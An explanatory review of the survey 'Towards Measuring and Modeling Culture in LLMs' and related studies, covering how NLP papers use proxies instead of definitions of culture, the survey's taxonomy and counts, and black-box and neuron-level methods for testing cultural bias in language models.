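# The survey "Towards Measuring and Modeling 'Culture' in LLMs"

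## What did the survey examine, and did it find any definition of culture?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. People all over the world use them, and since about 2020 researchers have studied how well they represent different cultures. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), by Muhammad Farid Adilazuarda, Sagnik Mukherjee and six colleagues, surveys that research. It covers about 90 papers from natural language processing (NLP), the study and development of computer systems for human language. Its main finding is that the papers all measure culture in some way but hardly ever define it.

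Adilazuarda and colleagues published the survey in November 2024 at EMNLP, a large NLP conference, held that year in Miami. Four of the eight worked at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, three at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, and Jacki O'Neill at Microsoft's Africa research institute in Kenya. Adilazuarda, a research assistant, and Mukherjee contributed equally. Monojit Choudhury, a professor of NLP at MBZUAI, comes last in the list of authors, which in this field usually marks the senior one. (A preprint also carries a ninth name, Ashutosh Dwivedi, that does not appear in the conference record.)

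"Towards Measuring and Modeling 'Culture' in LLMs" starts from the premise that existing models lean strongly towards Western, and especially American and English-speaking, cultures. It cites a 2022 study of value conflicts in GPT-3, a 2023 test of etiquette, and a 2012 paper on a questionnaire about human values, which is too old to be evidence about LLMs. The survey's own review gives further support, since almost all the papers it covers found that models did better on, or were biased towards, Western culture or the English language. Earlier work on conversational systems found that users from some cultures come to mistrust a system that lacks cultural awareness and eventually stop using it. The literature also raises the concern that biased models will reinforce dominant cultures until the world's cultures grow more alike, but this effect has not been measured.

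Each of those papers, however, based its conclusion on a particular dataset and a particular idea of what a culture consists of. For example, in 2023 Fajri Koto and colleagues tested models on Indonesian school exams, and in 2024 Koto and a partly different team tested models on common-sense knowledge specific to eleven Indonesian provinces. A model could do badly on either, so a reader told only that it "does badly on Indonesian culture" would not know which failure to expect.

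### Why culture resists definition

Adilazuarda and colleagues list three everyday meanings of "culture" that people often apply without noticing. It can mean heritage, such as art, music and food; how people from different backgrounds deal with one another, such as how one speaks in a meeting or what counts as polite; or the whole way of life that sets one group apart from others. Everyone also belongs to several cultures, through profession, religion, region, class and politics, and the situation determines which of them matters.

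Anthropologists, whose discipline grew up around the concept, have not agreed on a definition of culture either. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) complained that Clyde Kluckhohn had defined culture in eleven ways in about twenty-seven pages of a respected introduction to the field. Kluckhohn's definitions included "learned behavior" and "a precipitate of history", and after them he fell back on comparing culture to a map, a sieve and a matrix. Geertz argued that a scholar has to choose, and that even a narrow concept is an improvement if it is coherent. He took culture to be the "webs of significance" that people have spun and live in, so that studying a culture means interpreting it.

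The debate over how to define culture continues. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) describes current definitions as mostly too general and abstract for AI developers to turn into something they can measure. It adds that people follow much of their culture by intuition and struggle to put it into words, so a model that learns from text gets only fragments of it, with most of the context missing.

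Geertz also popularised the distinction between thin and thick description, which the survey borrows. He took it, along with the following example, from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A thin description records only the movement, which is the same for both boys. A thick description adds that the second boy did it on purpose, aimed it at one person, and relied on a code that the friend would understand. Ryle then adds a third boy, who makes the same movement to parody the wink and amuse his friends, and who might even rehearse it in front of a mirror.

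In the survey, a thin description is an outsider's report of the form "people of type X believe in Y", and a thick one also records how the people themselves explain what they do, which captures the insider's view. These are fair working definitions, but looser than the originals. Ryle's thin description covers only what a camera could record, and a camera can't record a belief, so "people of type X believe in Y" already contains more interpretation. Geertz was also more cautious about the insider's view. He held that anthropologists write interpretations of other people's interpretations, and that only a member of the culture can give a first-hand one. On that view, adding explanations to a dataset would make it thicker but wouldn't turn it into the culture itself.

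### How the authors chose and labelled the papers

The survey gives its size as "more than 90" papers in the abstract and as 90 in the section on method.

Adilazuarda and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP papers, and searched Google Scholar by hand. They used nine keywords: "culture", "cultural", "culturally", "norms", "social", "values", "socio", "moral" and "ethics". They also looked for papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and from the Web Conference. They then filtered the results manually and kept 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024. The method section doesn't give the number of papers before filtering or the rule for keeping one, so another team using the same method might select a different set.

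The survey excluded NLP research on culture that does not involve LLMs, as well as work on speech and on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Its chart of the papers nonetheless includes one from 2017, one from 2019, and a study by Ventura and colleagues of models that generate images from text. These few exceptions among 90 papers seem unlikely to have affected the main result.

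The survey deliberately leaves out human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, and research on technology in international development. Yet it recommends human-computer interaction, along with anthropology, as a source of better thinking about culture. Its finding about missing definitions therefore applies to NLP and is little evidence of how neighbouring fields treat the concept. The survey also acknowledges that its search could miss papers that never mention culture in their titles or keywords. Despite the word "modeling" in its title, it covers only measurement and leaves out work on building models that handle culture better or repairing those that do not.

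The labelling did not go as planned. The authors meant to record three things for each paper:

- the definition of culture it adopted,
- the method it used to probe the model, meaning to test what the model represents by giving it designed inputs,
- the languages and cultures it studied.

The survey team found no definitions of culture to record. According to MBZUAI's *Culture and bias in LLMs* (2024), a news article from the university where half of the team worked, they did the survey partly to learn how NLP researchers define culture, and they had not expected to find that nobody had defined it.

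The survey recorded the type of data that each paper used to represent cultural difference, in place of a definition of culture. It called this data a proxy for culture and sorted the proxies into twelve types. Demographic proxies, such as region or religion, identify whose culture is being studied, while semantic proxies, such as food or values, identify which part of life is being studied. The survey also noted which link between language and culture each paper dealt with, using a scheme that Daniel Hershcovich and colleagues proposed in 2022. The scheme has three parts: the knowledge that people in a culture share, the topics they find worth talking about (called "aboutness"), and their objectives and values.

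### The missing definition

In the abstract, Adilazuarda and colleagues write that none of the studies "explicitly define" culture. In the introduction, they make the weaker claim that the papers either attempt no definition or use a very high-level one, such as the way of life that distinguishes one group of people from others.

The weaker wording is accurate, unlike "none". "Way of life" is a definition, though it is too broad to guide a researcher, who could cite it and then test a model on recipes, proverbs or attitudes to divorce. "Towards Measuring and Modeling 'Culture' in LLMs" also credits Hershcovich and colleagues with a richer account of culture, and it includes that same 2022 paper in its chart of the papers surveyed, so "none" has at least one possible exception. That case doesn't affect the broader pattern, which is that researchers say little or nothing about what culture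 is and go straight to the data.

When a study doesn't define culture, its dataset serves as the definition. A team that tests models on food and drink has in effect defined culture as cuisine for that study, and a team that tests them on religious practice has defined it differently. Readers have to infer the definition from the test questions. Geertz similarly advised anyone who wants to understand a science to look first at what its practitioners do, before its theories.

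"Towards Measuring and Modeling 'Culture' in LLMs" calls the use of proxies a "wholly sensible strategy". Cultures are abstractions that no program can measure directly, but a dataset can hold concrete markers of cultural difference. The survey mentions the distinction between thin and thick in its background discussion, but does not call the proxies thin or use the distinction to sort the papers. It does not ask the field to agree on one definition of culture, which it considers virtually impossible. It criticizes researchers for not naming the facet of culture that their data captures, because nobody can then tell how the results of different studies fit together. It compares this problem with a similar one in NLP research on "bias", which Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had described in 2020.

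Adilazuarda, a co-author of the survey, told MBZUAI that a model's ability to represent culture "can't be simply represented as a number" drawn from its benchmark scores. Choudhury, another co-author, described the survey as a starting point and a framework that would let people "talk more meaningfully about culture".

### Did researchers ignore the difficulty?

Towards the end, the survey goes beyond criticizing the lack of definitions and makes a harsher claim. It says it is "quite surprising" that none of the studies acknowledges that culture has too many sides for a single definition, and that none tries to engage critically with the social science on the subject.

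*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) later examined the limitations reported in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 that explicitly mention culture. The most common, reported in 40% of the papers, was that the data covered too few cultures. The papers also reported doubts about their choice of proxy (roughly 37%), categories too coarse to capture variation within a group (28%), and datasets that stay fixed while culture changes (12%).

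The 28% and the 37% overlap only partly. Zhou and colleagues label each paper in their appendix, and some papers have the label for coarse boundaries but not the one for a limited proxy. About half of the 57 have at least one of the two. A few have a third label, for authors who worried that their proxies reduce culture to something smaller. One of these is a 2023 test of culinary bias by Shramay Palta and Rachel Rudinger, which Adilazuarda and colleagues also surveyed. The claim that nobody acknowledged the difficulty is therefore too strong if taken literally.

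The two reviews drew on different samples, and Zhou and colleagues describe theirs as illustrative rather than exhaustive. That explains only a little, because the samples overlap heavily. For example, both include Cao and colleagues' 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with human societies, and Zhou and colleagues record Cao and colleagues as questioning their own proxy.

A better explanation is that Adilazuarda and colleagues looked for a definition that a study had adopted, while Zhou and colleagues looked for caveats, which are much easier to add. An author can write at the end of a paper that nationality is a crude boundary for culture without changing the dataset, the analysis or the headline result. Engaging with theory would mean starting from an account of culture and choosing the data to fit it. Some papers did part of this. Reem Masoud and colleagues, also in both samples, built their study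 on the cultural dimensions of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, though adopting a ready-made model falls short of examining it critically. Despite the many admissions they counted, Zhou and colleagues reach a diagnosis close to the survey's. They treat the recurring caveats as signs of a gap in theory, which they propose to fill from sociocultural linguistics.

Some work since the survey does define culture. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) adopts a definition of culture as the processes through which people create and negotiate social meaning. It also repeats that few papers formally define culture, but it relies on the survey for this claim and so adds little independent evidence.

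*PerCul* (2025), a story-based test of how well models understand Persian culture, uses a definition of culture to decide what its dataset covers. The definition comes from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who divided culture into three levels: technical (facts that people can state precisely), formal (traditions and norms that people tend to notice only when someone breaks them) and informal (unconscious, emotional behaviour absorbed while growing up). *PerCul* leaves out the informal level because text rarely captures it and data on implicit behaviour is hard to collect from large populations. The dataset is still a proxy for culture, but readers can see which part it omits and why.

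## How does the survey classify the stand-ins for culture, and does the classification hold up?

The survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues sorts proxies for culture into twelve types. Seven are demographic and identify whose culture is studied: ethnicity, education, religion, race, gender, language and region. The other five are semantic and identify which part of life is studied: emotions and values; food and drink; social and political relations; basic actions and technology; and names. A paper can have labels from both groups. For example, a paper that tests LLMs on the moral values of one country has region as its demographic proxy and emotions and values as its semantic proxy.

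Real studies fit the classification less neatly. Palta and Rudinger's 2023 test of culinary bias consists of handwritten common-sense questions about food customs. The survey's chart lists it under food and drink and gives it no demographic label, although every food custom belongs to some group of people. Wibowo and colleagues built an Indonesian-language reasoning test around the Jakarta region because they thought it hard to define a general culture even for a single country. Its demographic proxy is region. The survey's text says the test covers many parts of life without focusing on any, but the chart puts it under emotions and values, so anyone who relied on the chart would mistake a broad test of local knowledge for a study of values.

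### What the counts show

The survey reports that 37 of the 90 papers use region as a proxy, 35 use language, and 17 use both. It doesn't say whether the 17 are included in the other two figures. An earlier version, which covered 39 papers, gave 19 for region, 19 for language and 13 for both. Those add up to 51, more than the 39 papers covered, so the 13 must be included in the other two figures. If the final version counts the same way, 55 of the 90 papers (61%) use region, language or both.

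The chart lists 27 papers under region and 25 under language, ten fewer each than the text gives, so the percentages are only approximate.

Regions are usually countries, though a few studies group countries into blocs and a few, like the Jakarta test, cover areas within a country. A typical study builds a dataset for one region or language and compares a model's results on it with those for Western culture or English. As the survey points out, "Western culture" is itself hard to define and contains many subcultures, so the baseline in these comparisons is as vague as the culture they measure.

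The survey also says that a majority of the studies focus on emotions and values, but its figure is 25 out of 55, or 45%. The 55 is probably the number of papers with a semantic label, and the 25 make up 28% of all 90 papers. The earlier version's figure was 19 out of 32, which was a majority, and the word "majority" seems to have been left in when the numbers were updated. Emotions and values is still a heavily studied area. Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute its popularity to the availability of ready-made questionnaires, such as the World Values Survey, and to wide interest in AI ethics.

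### Where the semantic domains come from

Four of the five semantic labels come from a list of 21 "semantic domains", or areas of meaning. The fifth, Names, is the survey's own addition. The other 17 domains on the list have no label, and the survey calls for large datasets on the neglected ones, including quantity, time, kinship, spatial relations and the body.

The list of domains comes from Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*. They took the domains from the chapters of a dictionary series that arranges vocabulary by topic, so the domains cover ordinary words whether or not culture has much effect on them. The survey, however, describes them as areas in which culture strongly influences how people use words. The list also has no domain for religion, music or art, although the survey gives heritage, such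 as art and music, as the first everyday meaning of "culture".

Thompson and colleagues tested whether words that are translations of each other mean the same thing. They compared 1,010 common meanings in 41 languages, using a program that represents each word by the contexts in which it appears on Wikipedia. For each word, they found the 100 closest words in the same language, translated them, and checked whether the translations were similarly close to the original word's translation. They repeated this in the other direction and averaged the two correlations.

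English "Tuesday" and Danish "tirsdag" align closely because both are close to the other days of the week. English "beautiful" and French "beau" align poorly because "colourful", "love" and "delicate" are close to "beautiful", but their French equivalents are much further from "beau". The closest words to "beau" include the French words for brother and father, probably because French uses "beau" to form its words for male in-laws.

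The domains that varied most between languages were the house, basic actions and technology, and motion. Quantity, time and kinship varied least, and the survey lists all three as neglected.

This weakens the case for studying quantity. Thompson and colleagues also compared the societies that speak the languages, using 92 non-linguistic traits such as how people make a living and whom they marry. More similar cultures did not have more similar number words. The remaining variation depended partly on how a language builds its numerals. French, for example, forms eighty as "four twenties". A model that gets this wrong has a problem with French grammar, which is weak evidence about its grasp of French culture.

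Words for kinship and time align well overall, but they align even better when the cultures are similar. The correlation between alignment and overall cultural similarity was highest for food and drink (0.29), followed by time (0.27), animals (0.26) and the body (0.23). For emotion words, it was among the lowest and not statistically significant. By this measure, LLM researchers have concentrated on an area where culture has little detectable effect on word meanings and neglected several where it has more.

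Research on values can still be worthwhile, because people in two countries can mean the same thing by "divorce" and disagree about whether it is acceptable, and a comparison of word meanings would miss the disagreement. The measure is also rough, correlating at only about 0.3 with people's ratings of how similar a word and its translation are. Results can also depend on the method. Thompson and colleagues found no relation between how concrete a word is and how well it aligns, but Lewis (2023), using a different method in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, reported from 35 languages that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. Researchers who take up the survey's call would therefore need a separate reason to study each domain, beyond the fact that nobody has studied it.

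### The example of Hindi pronouns

The survey's own example suggests one such reason. Hindi has three words for "you": the formal "aap", the normal "tum" and the familiar "tu". The choice depends on age, social power, the relationship between the speakers and the situation. When translating from English, however, ChatGPT used "aap" if the sentence was polite, "tu" if it contained slang, and "tum" otherwise. The survey credits this observation to a 2023 work by Sitaram and colleagues, probably *Everything you need to know about Multilingual LLMs* (Sitaram, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023), a conference tutorial outline that doesn't describe the translation test.

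The example is a good reply to the objection about word meanings. All three words mean "you", so a study of meaning could find little variation between Hindi and English even though the rules for using the words differ greatly. The same may be true of kinship terms. Two languages can both have a word for "uncle", but speakers of only one might use it to address a stranger.

*Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a later study with Choudhury as last author, examined a related choice on a larger scale. When referring to a third person, Hindi and Bengali writers must choose between an honorific (respectful) form and a plain one, even in a sentence as simple as "She is a doctor". The team collected 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language, about people, gods, animals and fictional characters, and used GPT-4o to label the forms.

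Honorifics show cultural patterns in a part of grammar that the survey's semantic labels don't cover. They appeared in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. In Hindi, honorifics were 4.5 times as common as plain forms in articles about men, but only 2.1 times as common in articles about women. The gap was smaller in Bengali, where the ratios were 7.4 for men and 5.5 for women. In both languages, infamous people, children and foreigners were less likely to get an honorific.

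Mukherjee and colleagues also had six models write and translate short descriptions of people and other beings, and concluded that the models departed from Wikipedia's patterns. But in this comparison the paper swaps Wikipedia's overall honorific percentages for Hindi and Bengali. GPT-4o's 56.1% in one Hindi translation task is below both percentages, but the claim that most models use more honorifics than Wikipedia in Bengali is unreliable because its baseline is almost nine points too low. GPT-4o's labels were also less reliable for Bengali, where they matched those of native speakers 85% of the time, compared with 93% for Hindi. Wikipedia isn't a clear standard of correct usage either, since native speakers in a small follow-up disagreed about which form to use for the same person.

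### The dimension that the final version dropped

The earlier version of the survey classified papers along a third dimension, the link between language and culture, taken from *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022). The final version organizes the proxies along only two dimensions.

That scheme has four parts, but the survey reports only three. It omits linguistic form and style, which covers how people say things, including how formal, direct or polite they are. For instance, a Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative that would sound rude in English, where people would normally ask a question. The survey's own example of Hindi pronouns fits best in this omitted category.

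Hershcovich and colleagues use beer reviews to illustrate aboutness, or what people in a culture find worth talking about. Researchers often use such reviews to test whether a program can tell favourable opinions from unfavourable ones. But the reviews mean little in a culture where nobody drinks beer, and they may cause offence where religion forbids alcohol, so a program could classify them perfectly in every language and still be of no use to many people.

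Adilazuarda and colleagues found no study of aboutness and thought it unclear how to build a dataset for one, because a test question already fixes the topic. Researchers would have to leave the topic open, see what the model brings up, and compare that with what people in the culture would bring up. The survey mentions regional search logs as evidence of people's interests, but these also reflect local events. It suggests that aboutness may require studies of people using real applications.

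### Are the two kinds of proxy independent?

The final version of the survey calls demographic and semantic proxies "orthogonal", meaning independent of each other. The earlier version said they were not orthogonal, because a study could use the moral values of a particular country as its proxy. That example shows only that a study can combine the two kinds of proxy, which it could also do if they were independent, so there was some reason to change the wording.

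However, the labels are not independent when one of them is language. Kinship terms, for example, are part of a language, so a researcher who switches from English to Chinese also changes the kinship terms. In their 2025 survey *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen point out that Chinese has separate words for elder and younger siblings, a distinction that an English translation can lose. If a model did worse on family relationships in Chinese, the result could reflect its general command of Chinese, its knowledge of Chinese families, or both. The two labels alone wouldn't show which.

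Names raise a similar problem, because the survey classes them as semantic proxies but some tests use them as demographic ones. A 2023 study by Haozhe An and colleagues, which the survey files under names, found that models associate people's names with gender, race and ethnicity. According to Liu and colleagues, an English dataset for measuring bias relied on that association, using "Amy" to stand for women and "Tyrone" for African American men. The two headings are useful for describing a study, but a researcher can't assume that changing one kind of proxy leaves the other unchanged.

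### Caste and other missing groups

Adilazuarda and colleagues say that the choice of demographic groups follows Western debates about diversity and inclusion, and so misses categories that matter more elsewhere. Their example is caste, a hereditary social rank that still affects people's chances of employment in India, although the 1950 constitution banned caste discrimination.

*They are uncultured* (Dammu, Jung and colleagues, 2024), which Choudhury co-authored, shows what such an omission can hide. The team gave eight models the start of a conversation between two colleagues about a job applicant and had the models continue it. In the caste version, the colleagues were Brahmins, a historically privileged group, and the applicant was a Dalit, from a group long confined to menial work. In the race version, the colleagues were White and the applicant was Black. The team mentioned these identities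 in the prompts but did not request anything hostile. They collected 30 conversations for each combination of model, version and one of four occupations, or 1,920 in total.

The researchers looked for seven kinds of harm, such as stereotyping, doubts about the group's competence or morality, and a lower chance of getting the job. They used GPT-4-Turbo to label the conversations after testing it on 100 that experts had labelled. Its labels matched theirs in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the type of harm. At least one harm appeared in 69% of the caste conversations and 48% of the race conversations. Perspective API, a common tool for detecting toxic language, gave most of them scores too low to trigger a review, because the models expressed hostile views without using obscene words.

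The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo are the best reason to add caste to the list. None of its conversations about race contained these harms, but some of those about caste did, so an audit that used only the familiar Western categories would have missed them.

The size of the gap is less certain, because Dammu and colleagues used only one pair of groups for caste, one for race, and a single hiring scenario. GPT-4-Turbo rarely produced either kind of harm, though it also did the labelling. The percentages describe models from early 2024, six of them small and open-source, and shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems.

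The study also measures how models treat Dalits, not what they know about how Dalits live. The survey notes the same limitation in most research on race, gender and religion, which examines stereotypes about a group rather than its culture. Adding a label for caste would draw attention to a missing group but wouldn't ensure that anyone studied its food, festivals or family life.

### A rival classification

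Liu and colleagues, who reviewed 127 papers, start from a working definition of culture as the ideas, language and social practices that people in a society develop by interacting with one another. They divide it into eleven elements in three branches:

- **Ideational:** concepts, knowledge, values, norms and morals, and artifacts such as poems and films.
- **Linguistic:** dialects, and styles, registers and genres.
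- **Social:** relationships, context, communicative goals and demographics.

The two surveys cover many of the same papers but often classify them differently. The table below compares their labels for the food, Jakarta and names studies, and for a 2024 study by Yong Cao and colleagues on adapting recipes between Chinese and English.

| Study | Semantic proxy in Adilazuarda and colleagues | Element in Liu and colleagues |
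|---|---|---|
| Food customs (Palta and Rudinger) | Food and drink | Values (bias) |
| Recipes (Cao and colleagues) | Food and drink | Concepts |
| Jakarta (Wibowo and colleagues) | Emotions and values | Knowledge (common sense) |
| People's names (An and colleagues) | Names | Values (bias) |

The semantic proxies mostly classify a dataset by its subject matter, while Liu and colleagues' elements classify it by the kind of cultural ability it tests. Both are useful. The proxies group the food customs and the recipes together because they concern the same part of life. The elements separate them because the first tests for bias and the second tests the ability to adapt ideas from one culture to another, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The elements also give the Jakarta test a more accurate label.

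Liu and colleagues' scheme has categories for several things that the proxies handle badly. Hindi pronouns fit under styles and relationships, kinship terms under relationships, and works of art under artifacts. The scheme also separates values from norms, and divides values further into general values, bias, hate and other perceptions, where the proxy scheme has only the label "emotions and values". The drawback of these finer divisions is that the elements overlap. For example, one 2024 study by Zhan and colleagues appears under norms, relationships, context and communicative goals.

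The proxy scheme records whose culture a study covers better than Liu and colleagues' scheme does. In theirs, demographics is one of eleven elements and has only five papers listed under it, although almost every dataset comes from some identifiable group. A reader can't tell from the entry for the Jakarta test, for example, that it concerns Jakarta. Someone who wants to know whether models have been tested on a particular people would do better with the demographic proxies, and could then use Liu and colleagues' elements to find out what those tests measured.

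## How are models tested for culture, and how far can the results be trusted?

Adilazuarda and colleagues sort tests of LLMs by whether they look inside the model. Black-box methods use only the model's responses. White-box methods also examine its internal states, such as the attention weights that control how much it draws on each earlier word. Almost every paper in the survey used black-box methods, and the authors came across no white-box study of culture.

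The survey divides black-box tests in two further ways. In discriminative probing, the model picks an answer from a fixed list, while in generative probing it writes freely and researchers compare or judge the text. Most of the papers used single-turn tests, which put the cultural context and the question into one prompt. Multi-turn tests spread them over several exchanges. Dammu and colleagues collected hiring conversations about caste, a generative test that the survey also cites as multi-turn.

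A test's format can change the result considerably. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models (ones anyone can download) on everyday etiquette in 75 countries. When the prompt named the country and offered two options, the models chose the documented behaviour in 76% to 87% of cases. When they wrote their own advice, it matched the documented behaviour in only 58% to 75% of cases. Guessing explains part of the gap, since picking at random between two options would be right half the time. *To Generate or Discriminate?* (Pandey, Saha and Choudhury) adds that generation is inherently harder because there are so many possible outputs, so a low score may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a cultural bias.

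### What the standard test can show

The survey's main example comes from Cao and colleagues' 2023 study of ChatGPT. They took a World Values Survey question on whether it is justifiable to claim government benefits one is not entitled to. They asked ChatGPT what people in a particular country believe and offered three answers: never justifiable, something in between, and always justifiable. Naming the country is an example of cultural conditioning, which means adding a cultural cue to a prompt to see whether the response changes.

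Researchers can use such a prompt to measure a model's accuracy for each country by naming the country, asking a series of questions, and counting how often the model's answer matches the one people there gave. If the model is right more often about Germany than about Morocco, it describes Moroccan opinion less accurately, at least when prompted this way. A high score can still mislead, because if most people in most countries answer "never justifiable", a model could do well by always choosing that answer, whichever country the prompt names.

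Alternatively, researchers can leave the country out of the prompt and compare the model's answers with those of every country to find the model's default. If the answers are closest to American ones, the default is American, but as Adilazuarda and colleagues point out, that doesn't mean the model would fail if asked about Morocco.

In the etiquette study, when no country was named, the models' free-form advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries more often than those of the other 70, by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. A test that never named the country would therefore have greatly overstated how badly the models handle the other 70.

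Researchers still use this design. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compares models' answers when they are told to use their default judgment, to answer from the perspective of a named culture, or to simulate one person with a given demographic profile.

### When irrelevant words change the answer

The survey's main objection to black-box tests is that details of wording and format unrelated to culture also affect a model's responses. If an answer changes after a researcher adds "Morocco" to a prompt, the cause could be the meaning of that word or just the addition of any word.

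In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, one of the survey's sources, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) added demographic profiles to prompts for 17 models and seven datasets on subjects such as hate speech and sentiment. In extreme cases, more than 80% of a model's predictions changed. No single change occurred in all the models, and the results varied widely with the phrasing of the prompt. The 80% figure also doesn't show how much of the effect any other added text would have produced.

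Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) measured that directly in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*. Four of the six authors also worked on the survey. They reasoned that studies of cultural bias had compared one treatment with another, or with nothing, but not with a placebo, as a drug trial does.

The experiment used nine kinds of cue. Four were cultural (a country, a personal name, a food and a kinship term), and five served as placebos (a disease, a hobby, a programming language, a planet and a house number). It combined 30 examples of each kind with five prompt wordings and 50 questions from each of four datasets. Two datasets should be sensitive to culture (EtiCor, on etiquette, and CALI, on inferences that depend on cultural background), and two should not (science questions from MMLU and everyday moral judgments from ETHICS). This produced 270,000 responses from each of four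 models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

For each question, the team counted how often each cue led to each answer across the five wordings, and calculated how much the counts varied from cue to cue. A model that used the cues sensibly would vary its answers most when given cultural cues on the cultural datasets, and very little otherwise. Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. The other three models' answers varied about as much with placebos as with cultural cues.

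On the science questions, whose answers should not depend on culture, naming India changed 7 of Llama's 50 answers and mentioning biryani changed 14. Another question was whether it is acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses after admiring them. When the prompt mentioned someone learning the programming language Groovy, Llama assessed the grammar of the statement and called it acceptable. When the language was Java, it made a moral judgment instead and answered that picking the roses was unacceptable.

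Some of the cultural cues were poorly chosen. The examples for Germany include Chiara, an Italian name, and the kinship term for Japan is "qi", apparently the Chinese word for "wife". Such cues may act like placebos and make the two kinds of cue look more alike than they are. ETHICS was also less neutral than the team had assumed, because the questions on which GPT-4's answers varied most were dilemmas that cultures might well resolve differently. Neither problem explains why a house number would affect an answer about etiquette. A more serious limitation is that the team measured how much the answers varied, which doesn't show whether a cultural cue moved them in the right direction.

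Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about demographic cues. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 1,500 online comments for offensiveness and 3,717 emails for politeness on a five-point scale. Some prompts gave the rater's gender, race, age, occupation and education. Placebo prompts gave the rater's height, star sign, house number and favourite colour, and something the rater enjoyed.

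The placebos changed the ratings substantially, sometimes by more than the demographic details did. But their effect was about the same whichever star sign or house number the prompt contained, while the effect of the demographic details varied with the group described. Claude's politeness ratings, for example, moved by an average of 0.16 points when the prompt described someone aged 18 to 24, and by 0.26 for someone over 65. Schäfer and colleagues therefore call the changes caused by demographic details more systematic.

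The evidence for this is modest. The differences are small on a five-point scale, the team ran each experiment only once, and patterns like the one between age and Claude's ratings appeared in only one of the two models. The team also recorded the size of these changes but not their direction, so the age pattern doesn't show that Claude rated emails more like older people do. Both studies found that irrelevant cues change the answers, but they disagree about whether demographic cues have a consistent additional effect.

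### Have newer models reduced the problem?

GPT-4's relative stability suggested that better models might solve the problem. Two later studies give little support for this, although they test demographic groups using American racial categories rather than national cultures.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine types of persona prompts, which tell a model to respond as a particular kind of person. They combined three ways of assigning the role ("You are...", "Think of...", or a short interview) with three ways of indicating identity (a name such as "Ms. Garcia", a plain description, or a description laid out like a form). They tested the prompts on five open models, using 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity.

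The type of prompt strongly affected the results. When an English prompt asked OLMo-2-32B to "think of" a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were not in English, but all were in English when the prompt gave the same identity in an interview. Using interviews or names in prompts also led to fewer stereotyped words in all five models.

Larger models were no better. Lutz and colleagues also asked 100 opinion-poll questions and compared the models' answers with those of real Americans from eight groups. The smallest model, OLMo-2-7B, came closest, while Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than random answers. This result is less damning than it sounds, because Llama-3.3-70B was good at identifying a group's majority opinion. However, in 88% of cases it put a probability of over 99.9% on a single answer, and people in real groups seldom agree that much.

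*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026) tested whether demographic cues move models' answers in the right direction. The study used 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and 7,210 texts that 971 people had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. It compared the spread of a model's ratings with the spread of a group's ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. In one case, four men and four women gave a comment the same average rating, but the men all chose the second or third lowest of five ratings, while two of the women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest.

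Their measure, the earth mover's distance, is the share of ratings that would have to move to turn one spread into the other, multiplied by the number of steps each must move. They divide this distance by its maximum, 4 on a five-point scale, and subtract the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. The men and women in the example are a distance of 1 apart, which gives a score of 0.75.

With no profile in the prompt, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile helped 10 of the 11 base models, which are trained only to continue text. Of the 12 models further trained to follow instructions, it helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five. On average, telling these models to answer as a Black person made their ratings less like those of Black raters, lowering their score by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness.

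The profiles moved the models' ratings consistently, but towards stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's ratings of offensiveness were only 0.003 above the overall average, but telling the instruction-trained models to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but the Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite. This weakens Schäfer and colleagues' case for demographic prompts, because a prompt can have a systematic effect and still misrepresent the group.

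Size again made no difference to how much a profile helped. The correlation between the two was almost zero (0.016) across all 23 models, although larger instruction-trained models generally matched human ratings better. The problem with demographic prompting therefore persists in newer open models. Neither study used placebo cues, so neither tested whether these models are less easily distracted by a house number. Neither study covered the leading commercial models, which are much more capable.

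### Looking inside the model

Adilazuarda and colleagues thought white-box methods would be easier to interpret and "likely more robust". They don't argue the point at length, but a plausible reason is that researchers who can see which information a model used to reach its answer can check whether a cultural cue affected the answer through its cultural meaning or merely by adding a word to the prompt.

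Several teams have since looked for neurons (individual units of the network) that are involved in handling culture. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) sets out to separate the neurons that respond to culture from those that respond to language. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) searched six open models for neurons that contribute to correct answers about culture. Switching off these neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30% but had little effect on general language tests.

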